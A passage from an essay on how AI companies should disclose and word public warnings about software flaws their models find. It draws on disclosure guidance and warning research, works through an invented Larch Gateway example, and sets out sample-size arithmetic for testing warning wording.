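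CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* gives the opposite advice: "Don't tease." In CERT/CC's experience, a skilled person who knows that a particular product feature has a flaw can often find it. How much a hint helps an attacker depends on how far it narrows the search. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) names Apple's "macOS Frameworks", which covers a great deal of code. The name of a single feature would be far more useful to an attacker. AI has also made searching easier since Willis wrote in 2025, so a hint probably gives away more now. A company should give a hint only when it can name somebody who will use it for defence.

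Some weaknesses have no single owner to notify. CERT/CC asks "Who Owns an Algorithm?" and concludes that the usual process may not suit a flaw in a method that many products share. Encryption raises the same problem. Anthropic and OpenAI sensibly went to the American government first, but no government can privately brief everyone who uses encryption. A public warning is therefore unavoidable, and it should be published with instructions for switching to a replacement.

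### Leaks and accountability

The more people a company tells privately, the more likely a leak becomes, but telling too few also causes problems. The partners in Project Glasswing had signed confidentiality agreements. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators pressed for wider sharing because the programme left out most financial supervisors. Anthropic later loosened the agreements and, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, told reporters that the partners had originally asked for them.

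CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises everyone involved to be ready to immediately publish whatever advice exists. Even a short acknowledgement from the maker that it is working on the problem helps organisations plan. In the days before the encryption announcements, rumours spread with no official advice to counter them. An AI company could avoid this by writing its public statement on the day it sends the first private report.

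A leak is one good reason to publish early. CERT/CC lists others, including attacks already under way and a maker who ignores the report or denies the flaw.

Private notice also makes it easier for a company to exaggerate its findings or hide its own delays. Anthropic limits this by keeping a public record with a hash and a date for each finding. VulnCheck used the record to point out that ten findings were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. A plain, regularly updated record like this can let outsiders hold a company to account without an alarming announcement.

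### What a useful warning contains

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) is the standard review of research on what makes people respond to public warnings about hazards such as floods, hurricanes and chemical accidents. According to the summary in Focus on Floods' *Communication of emergency public warnings* (2013), the review drew on over 200 studies and found that a warning's source, consistency, credibility and accuracy all matter. People respond more when a warning is clear and specific about the danger, the place, the time and what to do, and when different warnings agree.

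Most of this evidence comes from real emergencies, which is a strength, but a warning about AI capabilities can also inform attackers, a problem that flood warnings don't have. An AI company may therefore have to keep secret which product or method is at risk, the equivalent of the place in a flood warning, and be specific only about the action and the date.

Official guidance adds some rules based mainly on experience. The *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* from the CDC, the American public health agency, tells officials not to over-reassure people, to separate what they know from what they don't, and to explain how they will learn more. ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, which reproduces the CDC's principles, adds that "meaningful things to do" calm anxiety and restore a sense of control. Telling people to stay vigilant does not give them such things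 to do.

A warning should therefore tell readers:

- who is at risk
- when they need to act
- what to do
- why it works
- who has confirmed the danger and the remedy
- when the next update will come

If the company cannot answer one of these, it should say so, and explain why if it can.

The evidence implies different announcements for different audiences. In an invented example, Northfield AI has an unreleased model that found a flaw in Larch Gateway, a program that lets staff connect to their employer's network from home. Northfield privately told the program's maker about the flaw on 12 January, and the fix, version 8.2, comes out on 3 March.

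| Audience | Action | Deadline | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch's maker | Repair the flaw | 3 March | "Here are the flaw, a way to reproduce it and a suggested repair." |
| National cybersecurity agency | Test the fix and prepare matching advice | 3 March | "Please check our claim and tell us whether you agree with the advice." |
| Organisations that run a Larch server | Install version 8.2 | 10 March | "Version 8.2 closes this flaw. Install it by 10 March." |
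| Organisations that cannot install it in time | Disconnect the server from the internet | 10 March | "Keep the server offline until you have updated it." |
| Staff who connect through Larch | None | None | "You need do nothing. Your employer installs this fix." |
| Everyone else | None | None | "This flaw is not in anything you use. You need do nothing." |

Writing "you need do nothing" saves people effort and makes the other instructions easier to notice, though companies may be reluctant to do it. Many people in the password experiment by Zou and colleagues, for instance, no longer used the breached account. The line has to be true, and here it would be false if staff also had to update an app on their phones. It should also refer only to the flaw in question, so that nobody takes it as permission to ignore other updates.

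### Uncertainty, verification and promotion

Companies may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which 5,780 people saw facts on subjects such as migration and global warming with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was given in words rather than as a numerical range.

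A forecast such as "We expect other developers to have this ability in three to nine months" is therefore better than "others may have it soon", provided the company has a basis for the range. Readers can also check it later. However, the experiments were about published facts, not forecasts by a company with a commercial interest.

Such a company needs outside confirmation more than most. Anthropic hired six security firms to check its findings, and they confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they reviewed. But of the 5,087 reports that had reached maintainers by November, 3,225 had gone to them directly, without that check. Anthropic says the number of fixes is a more reliable measure than the firms' confirmation rate. Confirmation would be stronger if experts whom the company does not pay tested the claim and published their own assessment the day the company announces it. The cryptographers who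 reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers published theirs on the day the papers came out.

The warning should also leave out prices, offers of early access and claims that the model is better than its rivals. The company can advertise the model on another page and another day. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* notes that a catchy name doesn't make a flaw more dangerous, but the publicity can force vendors to put it ahead of other work. Publicity can also help, as it probably did with Heartbleed, and CERT/CC answers "Maybe" to the question of whether branding is good for security.

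Governments can also mix warnings with promotion. Caputo and colleagues report that on 5 December the American director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, issued a statement praising cooperation with AI companies as essential to "America's commercial leadership" and national security. The statement accompanied the companies' warning but didn't help people decide what to update.

Companies' warnings are more consistent when they agree on the message with officials beforehand. According to Caputo and colleagues, the companies and the government coordinated their statements that day to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days. They would have done better to agree on who was at risk, what those people should do and how urgent it was before any of them spoke. But officials may delay a warning for political reasons, so a company could set a date in advance for publishing the protective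 advice anyway, unless the law forbids it. This is a judgement, because nobody has compared warnings issued with and without such an agreement.

### An announcement before and after

Northfield's first draft might read:

> Our newest model has unprecedented hacking abilities. It has found critical flaws in software that millions of people rely on, and in the wrong hands it could cause catastrophic damage. We have decided not to release it. Selected customers can apply for early access. We urge everyone to stay vigilant.

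A better version would be:

> Our unreleased model found a way to break into Larch Gateway, which organisations use to let staff connect from home. Larch released a fix today, 3 March. If you run a Larch server, install version 8.2 by 10 March. It closes the opening our model used. If you can't install it, disconnect the server from the internet until you can. If you only connect through Larch, or don't use it, you don't need to do anything about this flaw. The national cybersecurity agency has tested the fix and agrees with this advice. We know of no attacks so far, but there may have been some we can't see. We expect other AI models to be able to find this flaw in one to three months. We will publish technical details on 2 April. Our next update will be at noon on 10 March, even if nothing has changed.

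| Change | Finding behind it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Names the product and who runs it | Schuetz and colleagues found that concrete warnings worked better than abstract ones | Trials |
| Gives the version to install and an alternative | In the mock shop, instructions doubled the share of people who logged out | Trials |
| Explains why the update works | Bigsby and Albarracín found larger effects when messages said that the action works | Trials, mostly compared with each other |
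| Drops "unprecedented" and "catastrophic" | Tannenbaum and colleagues found no gain from high over moderate fear | Trials |
| Gives a range of one to three months | Van der Bles and colleagues found that numerical ranges cost little trust | Trials on other subjects |
| Sets a date for installing the fix | People respond more to emergency warnings that are specific about time | Field records |
| Adds the agency's confirmation | The source and consistency of emergency warnings affect the response | Field records |
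| Delays technical details for 30 days | Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks began sooner after full disclosure | Field records |
| Tells some readers to do nothing | Redmiles and colleagues argue that people have limited effort to spend on security | Judgement |
| Drops the offer of early access | People doubted a salesperson's sincerity when the sales motive was obvious | Trials on salespeople, and judgement about AI |
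| Promises the next update | The CDC advises officials to explain how they will learn more | Judgement |

Nobody has tested all of these changes together against the kind of announcement they would replace. Some may add little once the others are in place, and fewer people may finish reading the longer text.

### How a company could test its wording

A company cannot test a secret announcement on thousands of people without leaking it, but it can test its standard wording on routine security updates and have the best version ready for an emergency. It should test notices that it or a software maker sends directly, because those can differ between groups, while people in every group will see the same news.

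The four-version password experiment by Zou and colleagues is a good model, though a software maker could count completed updates in its own records instead of using a follow-up survey. Everyone in the test should get the fix and correct instructions. The versions might differ only in whether they explain why the update works or ask the reader to choose a time to install it.

The test has to be large enough. Suppose that 20% of people normally install an update within a week and the company wants to detect a rise to 25%. The usual standard is 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real. A two-sided 5% test would wrongly report a difference one time in 20 if there were none. The number of people needed for each version is

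n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.225 × 0.775) + 0.8416 × √(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,094

Here 0.225 is the average of the two rates, and 0.775 is the share who don't act at that average. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.8416 for 80% power. Testing two versions takes 2,188 people, and testing four takes 4,376. To detect a rise from 20% to only 22%, the company would need about 6,500 people per version.

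Zou and colleagues had just under 300 people per version at follow-up, after about 15% had dropped out, so they could easily have missed a useful five-point rise. A company that relied on a follow-up survey and lost the same share would have to start with about 1,290 people per version to detect a rise of that size. If the notices go to employers, the company should randomise whole organisations and count each one once, because a single IT department usually installs the update for everybody.

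A version of a warning that gets more people to act could still do harm if it makes them trust the company less or feel more helpless. The company could ask people how much they agree that "the company is telling the truth about this flaw" and that "nothing I do will make a difference". With 1,094 answers per version, it could detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between versions. It should compare the answers about helplessness with its update records, and ask the same people both questions across several warnings.

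Before the test begins, the company should publish its main comparison and how much loss of trust it would accept. Otherwise it could try many comparisons and report whichever made it look best.

### Objections

Some critics will say that testing a warning is manipulation, because the company is looking for the words most likely to make people do what it wants. Bigsby and Albarracín list ethical concerns among the common objections to fear appeals. The charge is more serious when the company also profits from seeming powerful or responsible.

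One reply is that untested wording also influences people, but the company knows less about how. A better reply is that the company can choose the criteria for judging each version. It can allow only accurate versions and measure whether readers correctly understand whether they are at risk. It can also reject a version that scares people into acting when they don't use the product. If the company published every version and its results, readers could see how it had tried to persuade them.

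This only partly answers the charge. Two versions can be equally accurate while one plays on guilt or dread, and that version might do better in a test that counts only installed updates. The company would have to rule out some effective wording in advance, or let outside researchers choose the versions and run the test. People who think a company should never experiment on its customers without asking will still object. The company could ask for consent, though the customers who volunteer might be unusually careful.

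Another objection is that private notice is paternalistic, because people are exposed to a flaw for weeks while a company, a software maker and some officials decide when to tell them. This objection is strong when users could protect themselves without a fix, for instance by switching off a feature they don't need. The company should then consider publishing that advice early, even if it helps attackers somewhat. Early notice is much less useful when users can do nothing until the fix arrives, although some would still want to know so that they could change suppliers or press for a faster fix.

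The trial of health press releases described earlier offers companies some reassurance that a calm, specific warning will still get attention, since the more careful releases got as much coverage as the others. A plain warning about Larch might not need much coverage anyway, because most people don't run a Larch server and the maker can e-mail those who do. Coverage matters more for encryption, where thousands of organisations have to act and nobody has a list of them. A company may need publicity in that case, and it should put the instructions in the first few lines, which journalists are most likely to repeat.
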